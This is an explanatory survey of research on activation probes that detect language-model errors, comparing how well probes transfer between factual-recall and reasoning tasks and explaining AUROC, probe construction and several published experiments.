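# Detecting language-model errors from internal activations: factual recall compared with reasoning

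## Activation probes, factual recall and reasoning

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal numbers, called activations, as input and estimates whether the model's answer is wrong. Language models state falsehoods as fluently as truths, so a reader who does not already know the answer can't easily tell them apart, and a probe provides evidence beyond the text itself. It takes little extra computation, because the model already computes the activations while producing text, and it leaves the model unchanged. It does need access to the model's internals, which in practice limits most researchers to models whose developers publish the parameters.

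Some questions ask for a fact that the model must have stored during training, such as a person's year of birth. Others supply the necessary information and ask the model to work out an answer. Researchers disagree about whether a probe that catches errors on one kind of question also catches them on the other, and the dispute is hard to follow because people confuse three different findings. A probe may fail when it moves from one task to another. The activations may hold no trace of the error. Or they may hold a trace that adds little to what the text and the token probabilities already show. If a probe trained on trivia fails on algebra, for example, a new probe trained on algebra might still work.

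### From prompt to activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) studied two models, each with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so each token produced 32 vectors, one per layer.

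Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a small network that works on each token's vector separately. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the update for token i at layer ℓ as

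x_i(ℓ) = x_i(ℓ−1) + a_i(ℓ) + m_i(ℓ)

where x is the token's vector, a is what attention contributes and m is what the MLP contributes. Each layer adds to the vector and overwrites nothing, which is why researchers call the running sum the residual stream. When a probe reads "activations" or "hidden states", it is usually reading this sum at one layer and one token.

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. In these models, a token can draw on earlier tokens through attention but not on later ones. So the question's last token is the first whose vector can reflect the whole question, and a vector can reflect the whole answer only at the answer's end. Most probes therefore read the vector at one of these two positions.

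### Building a probe

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used a very simple method. They gave trivia questions to six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and saved the residual stream at the last token of each question, before the model answered. They then labelled each answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference, so each question gave them one vector per layer and one label. They avoided multiple-choice questions, where a lucky guess would be labelled right, and chose datasets on which the models got a middling share correct, since otherwise either the right or the wrong group would be too small to average.

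The label describes a model's answer, so the same question can be labelled "right" for one model and "wrong" for another. Labelling also involves choices that researchers tend to forget when they later compare results. For example, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, mostly used automatic rules to match answers to references, and they excluded every refusal.

Fitting comes next. In logistic regression, the most common choice, the probe has one weight for each entry of the activation vector h, plus a constant b:

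p(wrong) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here w·h means multiplying each entry by its weight and adding up the products; the outer function squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. With y = 1 for a wrong answer and y = 0 for a right one, training adjusts w and b to make the average of

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

as small as possible. This quantity grows large when the probe gives a confident score to the wrong side.

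The difference-of-means probe needs no optimisation at all. Take the average activation over the wrong answers, μ_wrong, and over the right answers, μ_right, and subtract:

w = μ_wrong − μ_right

score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖, where μ = (μ_wrong + μ_right) / 2

The score here is high for wrong answers, whereas Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their score is high for right answers. As a two-dimensional example, suppose activations for right answers average (1, 3) and those for wrong answers average (3, 1). The direction is (2, −2) and the midpoint is (2, 2). A new activation at (4, 1) lies (2, −1) from the midpoint. The dot product of that offset and the direction is 6, and dividing by the direction's length, 2.83, gives a score of about 2.1. The score is positive, so the activation is on the side of the wrong answers. Real probes do the same calculation in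 thousands of dimensions.

Logistic regression and the difference of means can produce different directions, and Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain why in *The Geometry of Truth*. Suppose the model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not at right angles to it. Logistic regression adjusts its weights to cancel interference from the unrelated feature, which separates the training examples well but means the weights no longer point along the truth direction. The difference of means doesn't make this correction. When the test data come from the same source as the training data, Marks and Tegmark add the correction by multiplying the difference of means by the inverse of the data's covariance matrix, which turns the method into linear discriminant analysis. They leave the correction out for unfamiliar data.

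Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues set aside 10,000 trivia questions solely for choosing which layer to probe. They tried every second layer in the smaller models and every fourth in the larger ones. Early layers did poorly, and performance levelled off around the middle of the model. *LUMOS* (2026) also describes sweeping over the layers and keeping the one that scores highest on a held-out development set. With dozens of layers to try, one will look good by luck, so the layer should be chosen on separate questions, and the final test should use questions that were not used to fit the probe or choose the layer.

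The probes need little training data. In the trivia experiments, 160 labelled questions were enough to give a robust direction, and 2,560 matched the result from the full set of 48,540.

### Measuring a probe with AUROC

Most of the experiments report one number, AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. To work it out by hand, take three wrong answers with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three right answers with scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, and compare every wrong answer with every right one:

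| | Right answer, 0.7 | Right answer, 0.3 | Right answer, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, 0.9 | in order | in order | in order |
| Wrong answer, 0.6 | reversed | in order | in order |
| Wrong answer, 0.4 | reversed | in order | in order |

Seven of the nine pairs are in the correct order, so AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means that the probe ranks answers in reverse rather than at random.

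AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring all the scores would leave it unchanged. It therefore does not show whether a score of 0.8 means an 80 per cent chance of error, or where to put the cut-off between "flag" and "let through". The choice of cut-off can matter a good deal. When Azaria and Mitchell tested their classifier on 245 sentences written by a model, the version reading the last layer reached an AUROC of 0.76 but sorted only 62 per cent of the sentences correctly at a cut-off of 0.5. Their classifiers called about 70 per cent of the sentences true, when slightly under half were. After they used some of the sentences to set a better cut-off, accuracy on the rest rose to 71 per cent.

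### Recall, reasoning, and questions that need both

Factual recall means answering from a fact stored in the model's parameters. An example from Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues is "What year was Thabo Mbeki born?" The question contains nothing from which the model could work out the answer, 1942. A reasoning task gives the model the information it needs, and the model has to work out the answer in several steps. Their experiment also used GSM8K, a standard set of school word problems. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the question is how many she sold in all. The model can solve this without recalling any fact about the world, by calculating 48 / 2 = 24 and then 48 + 24 = 72.

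Many questions require both recall and reasoning. "How old was Thabo Mbeki when Barack Obama was born?" is a multi-hop question, meaning that its answer depends on more than one fact. The model has to recall 1942 and 1961, then subtract to get 19. A wrong answer could come from a bad date or bad arithmetic, and labelling it only as "wrong" does not distinguish the two. Researchers also do not always classify questions the same way. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues describe their questions about Olympic medals as multi-hop, though a model could answer "Which country won gold in this event in 1948?" from a single stored association.

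Researchers have a fairly detailed account of what happens inside a model during pure recall. Geva and colleagues studied two older models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). They gave each model about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", then disabled parts of the computation to see which ones the correct completions depended on.

Factual recall begins at the subject, where the early MLP layers add related information to the vector at the subject's last token. Geva and colleagues mapped this vector to its 50 highest-scoring vocabulary items. In the higher layers, close to half of these items were words found in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For "Iron Man" they included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". Disabling ten consecutive early MLP layers cut this share by about 88 per cent, while disabling attention cut it by less than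 30 per cent.

Attention then carries information about the relation ("is owned by"), and later about the subject, to the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. Blocking the last token's access to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60 per cent, while blocking its access to the other words lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent.

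The last step is extraction, where attention picks out the answer (Apple) from everything the model associates with the subject (Beats Music). In 68 per cent of the prompts given to GPT-2, at least one attention update at the last token had the eventual answer as its top word. In the subject's vector, the answer ranked around 1,000th on average, so attention had not simply copied the most prominent word there.

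This is good evidence, but only for correct one-token completions by two small models. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) extended the tracing to false answers in two newer models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They found that the models produce some false answers, termed associated hallucinations, through the same internal pathway as correct recall.

Written reasoning works differently. When a model solves the clip problem with a chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes before its final answer, the 24 for May becomes a token in the text, and every later token can attend to it. The final 72 then depends on dozens of passes through the layers, each at a different position, whereas a recalled date can come from a single pass. At the end of a recall question, the subject's associations are already in place, and a probe may pick up whether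 there is anything to extract. At the end of a word problem, the activations may show that the problem looks hard, but they cannot contain an arithmetic mistake the model has not yet made. This may explain a result from Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, who found that the direction they had trained on trivia questions failed to predict errors on the GSM8K word problems.

### When a probe reads, and what it predicts

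A probe can read activations before the answer, during the reasoning, or after the answer, and the choice strongly affects how well it detects errors. Orgad and colleagues fitted the same kind of linear probe at several tokens of the same responses. For Mistral-7b-Instruct on trivia, AUROC was 0.76 at the end of the question, 0.85 at the exact answer token, and 0.71 at the last token of the response. The exact answer is the part of the response that determines whether it is correct, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut, and they used another model to find it. On a set of mathematics questions, AUROC at the same three positions was 0.72, 0.92 and 0.74. Testing only the last token would have considerably underestimated how well the activations can reveal errors.

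When a model samples its answers with some randomness, a probe that reads activations at the end of the question can only estimate how likely the model is to answer correctly, because those activations are identical whether the sampled answer turns out right or wrong. Such a probe can still warn of a likely error before the model starts its answer. A probe applied during the reasoning can also use the working so far, but the model may still make a mistake or correct one afterwards.

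Probes also differ in their target, meaning what the labels mark as wrong. In the Mbeki and Obama example, suppose a model writes that Mbeki was born in 1943, that Obama was born in 1962, and that the answer is therefore 19. Both dates are wrong, but the final answer is right. A probe for wrong final answers should flag nothing, while a probe for wrong steps and a probe for false statements should both flag the two dates. These last two probes may differ on the subtraction. The statement "1962 minus 1943 is 19" is true, but as a step in this argument it relies on two false dates, so whether it counts as an error depends on the annotators' instructions.

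Statement probes also usually read sentences written by the experimenter, so the label records whether the sentence is true and is the same for any model. A probe that works on these statements may therefore not work on a model's own answers. Marks and Tegmark decline to assign a truth value even to a question followed by its answer, such as "What country is Paris in? France". Much of the apparent conflict between later experiments comes from comparing probes that read activations at different points or were trained on different labels.

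### Early work, 2022–2023

This line of research began with *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues added an extra output to a language model and trained it to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. They called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". For each trivia question they sampled 30 answers; if 20 were right, the training data held 20 copies of the question marked "I know" and 10 marked "I don't know". With a model of 52 billion parameters, the AUROC on unseen trivia was 0.86. Because they retrained the entire model along with the new output, the method was not quite a probe, and the training may have created part of the signal. They also asked the model whether its proposed answer was true, which gave a score called P(True) that later experiments compare with probes. The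 same year, Burns and colleagues introduced a method that needs no labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. As Marks and Tegmark describe it, the method takes pairs of statements with opposite truth values and looks for a direction along which the two members of each pair are far apart. Azaria and Mitchell put its gain over asking the model outright at about 4 per cent, and objected that it needs training data from the topic under test.

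In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell compiled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, trained a classifier on five of the topics and tested it on the sixth. The classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers rather than a linear probe. Its average accuracy was 71 per cent on OPT-6.7b and 83 per cent on Llama 2 7B, while prompting OPT-6.7b with worked examples did barely better than chance. Levinstein and Herrmann soon pointed out that the probes failed on sentences containing the word "not". Later that year, Marks and Tegmark tested probes on very simple statements and, for some of them, their negations or opposites. In the two larger Llama 2 models they tested, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers ("x is larger than y", "x is smaller than y") were more than 95 per cent accurate at judging whether a Spanish word had been given its correct English meaning. Adding the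 difference-of-means direction to the activations of false statements moved the 13-billion-parameter model 85 per cent of the way to treating them as true, compared with 33 per cent for the logistic-regression direction learned from the same data. Probes trained only to tell likely text from unlikely text did poorly, so the direction represented more than plausibility. It may still not represent truth, because all the statements were simple and uncontroversial, and Marks and Tegmark concede that such data cannot separate what is true from what is commonly believed.

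## Probes that carried over to a different kind of task

In three experiments, a probe kept working on a new kind of task without retraining. One was trained on invented names and dates and worked on competition mathematics, another moved from science and common-sense questions to factual statements, and the third from bare sums to sums inside word problems. In contrast, the direction that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found with trivia questions did not carry over to school word problems. The three successful probes read activations at different moments and learned from different labels, which gives some clues about when transfer works.

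### From invented names and dates to mathematics

Most error probes give one score to one short answer. A single score is of little use for a page of medical or legal advice that mixes true and false details, because the reader needs to know which ones to doubt. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, therefore scored every token. They looked for false entities, where an entity is a person, organisation, place, date, quantity or citation. An entity has a clear first and last token, so a detector can score it as soon as the model writes it, whereas a claim may run over a whole sentence.

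To get labeled examples, the researchers had models answer prompts from LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 requests for factual information, and from a new set about ten times as large, which includes biographies, landmark court cases and requests for references. They added a request for as many specific details as possible to every prompt, so that the answers would contain many invented ones. Claude 4 Sonnet, a language model with access to web search, then picked out the entities and marked each one as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The researchers counted the last two as false. A real name or date could also count as false if it was wrong in its sentence, as when a model gives 1943 as the year of Mbeki's birth.

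These labels contain errors. A human annotator agreed with 84 per cent of the labels in a sample of 50. In a separate check, the researchers planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages. Claude found 81 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 16 per cent of the unaltered entities.

The probe is logistic regression, applied at every token of the response and reading a layer about 95 per cent of the way up the stack. Token-by-token training raises a problem, because a false entity usually contains harmless tokens. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong. Obeso and colleagues therefore combined two losses:

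loss = (1 − ω) · Σ_tokens c_i · L(y_i, p_i) + ω · Σ_entities L(y_s, max p_i)

L is the logistic-regression loss given earlier, p_i is the probe's score for token i, and y is 1 for a false entity and 0 for anything else. The weight c_i is 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 for the rest, because most tokens are outside entities. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe learns from every token at first. By the end, it has to give a high score to only one token of each false entity, but low scores to all the tokens of a true one. An entity's final score is the highest score among its tokens.

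The researchers also trained a version with LoRA adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to the model's layers. This version detects more errors but alters the model, so strictly speaking it is not a probe. For their two main models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, they trained on about 25,000 responses written by five models, of which about 3,000 were trivia answers and the rest were long texts.

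They compared the probes with three measures that need no activations. Token entropy is the spread of the model's probabilities over possible next tokens, and perplexity is high when the model picks a token it gave a low probability. Semantic entropy requires ten alternative answers, which another model groups by meaning. If p_c is the share of answers in group c, semantic entropy is −Σ p_c log p_c. Ten answers that agree give 0, while eight answers of "1942" and two of "1943" give 0.50. The table compares the probes' AUROC with that of the best of the three measures on each of four test sets.

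| Test set | Model | Best measure without activations | Linear probe | LoRA version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers (LongFact) | 8B | 0.760 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| Long factual answers (LongFact) | 70B | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| Medical answers (HealthBench) | 8B | 0.665 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| Medical answers (HealthBench) | 70B | 0.647 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 8B | 0.938 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
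| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 70B | 0.842 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 8B | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 70B | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The probe did as well on HealthBench's medical answers, which were not used in training, as on LongFact. Its advantage over the other measures was also largest on HealthBench. Asking the model whether one of its sentences contained a hallucination worked fairly well on trivia, with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.89, but poorly on long answers, where the AUROC was 0.58 to 0.68. But the linear probe still missed many errors in LongFact. When the cut-off was set so that it wrongly flagged a tenth of the true entities, it caught only 59 per cent of the false ones for the 8B model and 65 per cent for the 70B model.

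MATH, a set of competition problems, was also absent from training. Because a worked solution has no entities to label, Obeso and colleagues instead labelled each of 500 responses by whether its final answer was right, and gave the whole response the score of its highest-scoring token. The linear probe still reached 0.845 on the 8B model and 0.864 on the 70B model. Semantic entropy, which requires ten extra solutions to every problem, was very slightly better on the 8B model, but the probe scored 0.07 higher on the 70B model.

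This is the most striking of the three transfers, but its figures measure how well the probe ranks whole solutions, so they are not directly comparable with the LongFact figures, which measure how well it ranks entities. Solution length may also inflate the figures. A longer solution has more tokens and so more chances of a high score, and hard problems probably lead to both longer solutions and more mistakes. The researchers scored entropy and perplexity by the same highest-token rule, and both did worse than the probe, so length is unlikely to explain everything. A baseline using length alone would show how much it explains. Even if the probe ranks whole solutions well, its highest-scoring token may not mark the mistake.

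The probe may have carried over partly because it had already learned to score numbers, since the labelled entities included quantities such as "43.5 meters". The long training texts probably mattered too. In a separate experiment on the 8B model, a probe trained only on long texts came within 0.05 AUROC of a trivia-trained probe when both were tested on trivia. On long texts, the probe trained only on trivia stayed about 0.10 behind, no matter how many trivia answers the researchers added to its training data. Trivia seems to be a narrow training set, which may be part of the reason that the direction Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues learned from it failed on word problems.

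Obeso and colleagues also ran each model over text that other models had written, and scored the text with the LoRA version of the detector trained for the reading model. AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the reading model's own text. The detector used only the reading model's activations, which can't contain the writing model's private uncertainty, so it must rely on how the reading model represents the text. Such a signal could also help detect errors in mathematics, where a model may represent a bad step as odd once it is written.

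As a practical test, the researchers made the models stop and decline to answer when any token's score passed 0.5. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the 70B model's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 28 to 50 per cent. But it attempted only 19 per cent of the questions instead of 76, so the share of all questions that it answered correctly fell from about 21 per cent to under 10. The researchers consider this loss too large for real use. Others have since built on the approach. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) uses the LongFact annotations to train linear and nonlinear probes for Qwen2.5-7B, and reports that they outperform token entropy and perplexity. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes probes that find invented entities as a model writes, and others that grade its corrections and retractions.

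### From reasoning questions to factual ones

*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026), by a team at Adelaide University and partner institutions, studies transfer in the opposite direction. Each question comes with one correct candidate answer and one or more wrong ones. The model reads the question followed by each candidate in turn, rather than writing its own answer. A detector scores every candidate and selects the one with the highest score. Selection accuracy is the share of questions on which the correct candidate scores above all the wrong ones, so guessing among four candidates gives 25 per cent.

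This test is more forgiving than AUROC in one respect, because it compares candidates only with others for the same question. If the correct candidate scores 0.4 and the others score 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the detector succeeds, even if a wrong candidate for another question scored 0.9. A detector might therefore do well on this test without having a single cut-off that works across questions. The Adelaide team acknowledges that it never tested the detector on answers in isolation.

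The detector has three parts. The first reads the change in each token's vector from one layer to the next:

d(t, ℓ) = h(t, ℓ+1) − h(t, ℓ)

*Truth as a Trajectory* (2026), by Damirchi and colleagues, uses the difference between the residual stream before and after each layer, which is what the layer's attention and MLP add. Information that stays the same through the layers, such as the identity of a word, tends to cancel out in the subtraction, so the detector has fewer superficial clues about a particular dataset. A small recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, takes these differences across all tokens and layers as input.

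Subtraction also removes useful information, since the same change may mean different things depending on where it starts. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, a linear probe on the full vector at one layer selected the right answer 68.6 per cent of the time, against 62.2 per cent for the differences alone. The Adelaide team therefore added a direction reader and a region reader, which each restore some of the missing information in a restricted form. Both use six middle and later layers and rescale every vector to length 1. The direction reader keeps the vectors' directions, both at the answer's last token and averaged over the answer. The region reader takes only the last token, compresses its vectors and replaces the result with the nearest of 128 learned reference points, which keeps only the answer's rough location in activation space. A final network combines the three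 outputs into one score.

The full detector has about 5.1 million trainable parameters, compared with about 4,100 for a linear probe on the same model, Llama-3.1-8B. The team trained it on one benchmark at a time, with at most 10,000 questions, and tested it on the others. On unseen reasoning benchmarks, it beat the linear probe by 10 to 21 percentage points and the differences alone by 7 to 12. When trained on ARC-Challenge, for example, the full detector averaged 75.2 per cent on unseen benchmarks, compared with 64.1 for the linear probe and 63.2 for the differences alone.

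"Reasoning" is a loose term here. The training sets contain questions about school science, everyday objects, people's motives and how a described event continues. Many of these questions depend on stored knowledge and need little working out, so the detector had probably already been trained on recall errors when it was tested on factual questions.

Those tests came from two sources. In FACTOR, every wrong candidate is a correct completion of a passage with one fact changed. VitaminC pairs a claim with a piece of evidence and asks whether the evidence supports it, so the necessary information is in the prompt and the task is closer to reading comprehension than to recall. The Adelaide team left out TriviaQA and HaluEval, two common choices, because simply picking the shortest candidate scored 88.8 and 95.9 per cent on its versions of them. The selection accuracies, in per cent, were:

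| Test set | Linear probe | Differences only | Full detector | Model's own likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTOR, Wikipedia | 30.0 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 57.9 |
| FACTOR, news | 31.2 | 44.9 | 58.2 | 72.3 |
| FACTOR, expert | 55.5 | 50.8 | 69.5 | 74.6 |
| VitaminC | 62.3 | 57.6 | 67.1 | 65.1 |

The figures for the three trained methods are averages over three of the six training sets, which the team chose because they had transferred best to other reasoning benchmarks. This is fairer than choosing by the factual results, but it still inflates the method's lead. The team reports that averaging over all six narrows the lead without removing it. Each figure also rests on a single training run. Across the 12 combinations of training set and factual test, the full detector beat the differences in all 12 and the linear probe in 11. It trailed the probe by 0.4 points on FACTOR's expert set, which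 has only 236 questions.

The last column of the table matters more for catching factual errors. It shows a method that needs no training or activations and simply picks the candidate whose tokens have the highest average log-probability under the model. This method beat the detector by 5 to 14 points on every FACTOR set but trailed it by 18 points on the eight reasoning benchmarks, 55.1 per cent against 73.1. The Adelaide team plausibly explains that changing one fact in a fluent passage also makes the passage less probable, so likelihood comes close to measuring truth on FACTOR. A bad answer to a science question need not be improbable in the same way. The detector's error signal therefore transfers to FACTOR but, on its own, does worse there than the probabilities the model already outputs. Combining the two might still improve on either.

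On VitaminC the detector beat likelihood by 2 points and led for two of the three training sets. The team gives chance on VitaminC as 25 per cent, but this is hard to reconcile with its base rate of 54.4 per cent for guessing whether a candidate is right. If each question has one correct candidate, that base rate implies little more than two candidates per question. Guessing would then score closer to 50 per cent, which would make the result of 67.1 per cent much less impressive.

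A probe can transfer poorly even when the activations hold usable information. The linear probe scored 30.0 per cent on the Wikipedia part of FACTOR, barely above chance, but when the Adelaide team trained a linear probe on that set, accuracy reached 52.6 per cent at the best of the six layers it tried. The full detector scored nearly as much, 51.9 per cent, without any training on FACTOR. On VitaminC, the detector scored 67.1 per cent, while a linear probe trained on that set reached 89.0 per cent, so the detector left much of the available signal unused.

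The results held up on two larger models, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The detector averaged 64 and 62 per cent on them across VitaminC and the Wikipedia part of FACTOR, while neither simpler method scored much above 50. The best layers to read differed somewhat by task. On Llama-3.1-8B, the middle third gave the best average on reasoning, while using all the layers gave the best average on the factual sets, mostly because of FACTOR's expert questions. The team suggests that factual judgements draw on late layers close to the output, which would also explain why likelihood does so well on them.

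### From sums to word problems

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) studied a much smaller change of task in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*. They asked Gemma 2 2B, a small 26-layer model, to add two three-digit numbers whose sum was below 1,000. They read the residual stream at the equals sign, the last token before the answer. Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, so the next token is the hundreds digit. This digit was a good target because the model got it wrong in all but one of the 3,329 errors it made on about 320,000 sums.

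They began by trying to read digits from the activations. In the late layers, the vectors for different digits lie roughly in a circle, so one of their probes projects the activation onto a plane and measures its angle θ:

digit = 10 · θ / 2π

An angle of 252 degrees, for example, corresponds to the digit 7. A probe that read the digit's value as a position along a single direction failed, but one with a separate weight vector for each of the ten digits succeeded. The successful probes were about 92 per cent accurate at recovering the digit the model was about to write. They were also over 90 per cent accurate at recovering the correct digit, even though the model got many of the 800 sums in the dataset wrong.

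Two such probes, one for the model's digit and one for the correct digit, can be used together to detect errors, because the model has probably made a mistake if the two digits differ. Sun and colleagues also trained a small network to classify the activation directly as right or wrong. On balanced data, where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, most of their detectors exceeded 90 per cent accuracy in the late layers and some approached 95. Under ordinary conditions, the model gets about 1 per cent of these sums wrong. In 10,000 sums, a detector that was right 90 per cent of the time on both correct and incorrect answers would catch about 90 of the 100 errors, but it would also flag about 990 correct sums.

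For the transfer test, the researchers took the GSM8K word problems that need only addition and put in new three-digit numbers. In one problem, Sarah has 771, 611, 505 and 758 pounds of various flours. The total is 2,645 pounds, but the model answered 2,745. The researchers had the model write each step as an equation, and they read the activations at the equals sign, as before. They kept one step from each response, either the first wrong step or, if every step was right, the first step. This gave them 685 steps.

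Detectors trained on these steps reached 80 to 90 per cent accuracy. Detectors trained only on bare sums reached about 85 per cent on the same steps, so they lost very little accuracy on word problems. When the model could freely mix words and numbers in its working, the best detector reached 72 per cent, which is still well above 50 but shows how much the fixed equation format had helped. Results for bare sums and structured word problems were similar on a second model, Phi-3.

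Sun and colleagues then used a detector to prompt corrections. When it flagged a step, they added a remark that the step looked suspicious and had the model redo it. The detector flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones. The model repaired at most 21 of the wrong steps (11.8 per cent) and left all 22 correct steps unchanged. When told instead that the step was "definitely wrong", the model repaired 9 per cent of the wrong steps and made one correct step wrong.

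The experiment is mainly useful as evidence about the activations, because the correct answer to every step is known exactly and the researchers could vary the setting while keeping the operation the same. Steps like these can be checked without a probe, since both numbers are in the text and a calculator would catch every wrong sum. The probe also cannot detect whether the model chose the right numbers to add.

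### Does the probe do the addition itself?

A probe that recovers the correct digit when the model is about to write a wrong one might be finding an answer that the model computed but failed to use. However, the activations also contain the two numbers being added, so a probe with enough capacity could produce the correct digit by learning to add them itself.

Sun and colleagues tested whether the probe was doing the addition itself. At layer 5, early in the model, small neural-network probes could recover the individual digits of both numbers with 88 to 100 per cent accuracy, but probes could not recover the correct sum until much later layers. The researchers argue that if the probe were doing the addition, it should have succeeded as soon as the two numbers were available.

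The argument is reasonable but not conclusive. A separate probe reads each digit, whereas a single probe would have to use all the digits together. Later layers might also hold the same numbers in a form that is easier to add. The probe does not need to compute the entire sum, either. In 327 + 471, the hundreds digits alone limit the answer's first digit to 7 or 8, depending on whether the tens carry over. A late-layer probe could take a rough total and a weak trace of the carry, both computed by the model, and combine them better than the model's own output stage does. The researchers favor a similar explanation, in which the probe refines partial and noisy information about the result. They do not claim that the activations contain a clean copy of the right answer.

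A further test would be to train the same probes, at the same late layers, on a quantity that the task doesn't require, such as the difference between the two numbers in an addition problem. If the probes could predict it accurately, that would suggest that they can do arithmetic by themselves.

Separate evidence makes it plausible that late layers contain information the model doesn't use when it checks its work. *The Validation Gap* (2025) traces how four small models detect mistakes in written arithmetic. The models compute results mainly in their late layers but check them in the middle layers, before the result is fully computed. The checking relies heavily on attention heads that test whether the numbers in the solution match on the surface. An outside classifier that reads the late layers, where the result is available, could therefore detect an error that the model misses when asked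 to check, without doing any addition itself.

### Why these transfers may have worked

| | Facts to mathematics | Reasoning questions to factual ones | Sums to word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text behind the test activations | The model's own solution | A candidate answer from the dataset | The model's own working |
| Moment of reading | Every token of the solution | Once the candidate is in the text | Just before the result of a step |
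| Unit labelled in training | One entity | One candidate | One sum |
| Unit labelled in the test | One whole solution | One candidate | One step |
| Change of task | Large | Moderate | Small |

All three detectors read activations at the answer itself or where a particular result was due, whereas the trivia probe that failed on word problems read only the end of the question. Reading at a later position also helped Orgad and colleagues within a single task, but it is not enough to ensure transfer. The Adelaide team's linear probe also read the activations after the candidate answer, and it scored barely above chance on two of the three FACTOR sets. The larger detector did far better with the same training data, so the form of the probe can determine whether transfer succeeds.

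Fine-grained labels probably help, because they mark where the error is. The addition detector was trained on a label for each sum and tested on the same kind of label in the word problems. Obeso and colleagues trained on labels for entities and tested on labels for whole solutions. The highest-token rule connected the two, since one suspicious token was enough to flag a solution. But the detector trained on reasoning questions transferred even though it had labels only for whole candidates, so token-level or step-level labels can't be essential.

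Task similarity is the most obvious explanation for the addition result. The operation, the token and the size of the numbers stayed nearly the same, and accuracy was much lower when the model wrote its working freely. The factual tests in the Adelaide experiment had the same format as their training data, a choice between supplied candidates, and probably required some of the same knowledge. Similarity explains much less of the transfer from invented entities to mathematics. A more likely cause there is the variety of the training data, which included long texts on many subjects from five models.

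These explanations remain guesses because the experiments differ in several ways. To test them directly, researchers could retrain Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probe on the same trivia questions, this time reading the activations at the answer tokens, and then apply it at each equals sign in the word problems. If it worked, where the activations were read would explain much of the original failure; otherwise, the narrowness of trivia as training data would become the more likely cause.

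## False answers that look like correct recall

A probe can miss errors in factual recall even when it was trained on the same kind of error. Cheang and colleagues split two models' false answers into two groups and trained separate probes for each group. The probes detected one group very well and the other poorly. The researchers conclude that activations mainly reflect whether the model is drawing on stored information about the subject, which it usually, but not always, does when its answer is right.

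Cheang and colleagues give the example of Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. This association can lead a model to answer "Chicago" both when asked where he studied and when asked where he was born. They count the first answer as true and the second as false, since he was born in Honolulu. (Both answers are actually false, because Obama studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts. He taught in Chicago, so the example works with "taught" in place of "studied".) The model relies on the same stored link in both cases, so its activations may look much the same whether the answer is true or false.

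An associated hallucination, or associated error, is a false answer that comes from a strong association with the subject. If the answer depends little on anything the model has stored about the subject, it is an unassociated hallucination. For example, a model that has stored little or nothing about Brenda Johnston may still complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with a plausible city, such as Portland.

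### How the researchers sorted the errors

Cheang and colleagues took their facts from Wikidata, an open database that stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as a person, "father" and the father's name. They used only people as subjects and only four relations: father, mother, spouse and date of birth. They left out places because a city, a state and a country can all be right answers to the same question, so the Obama example does not come from their test data. They also left out citizenship, which a model can often guess from the look of a name.

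A template turned each subject and relation into a prompt, such as "The name of the father of [subject] is". LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 completed the prompts with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so each model had a single answer to each prompt. A program extracted the name or date from the answer and compared it with Wikidata. If they didn't match, another language model judged whether the answer was right.

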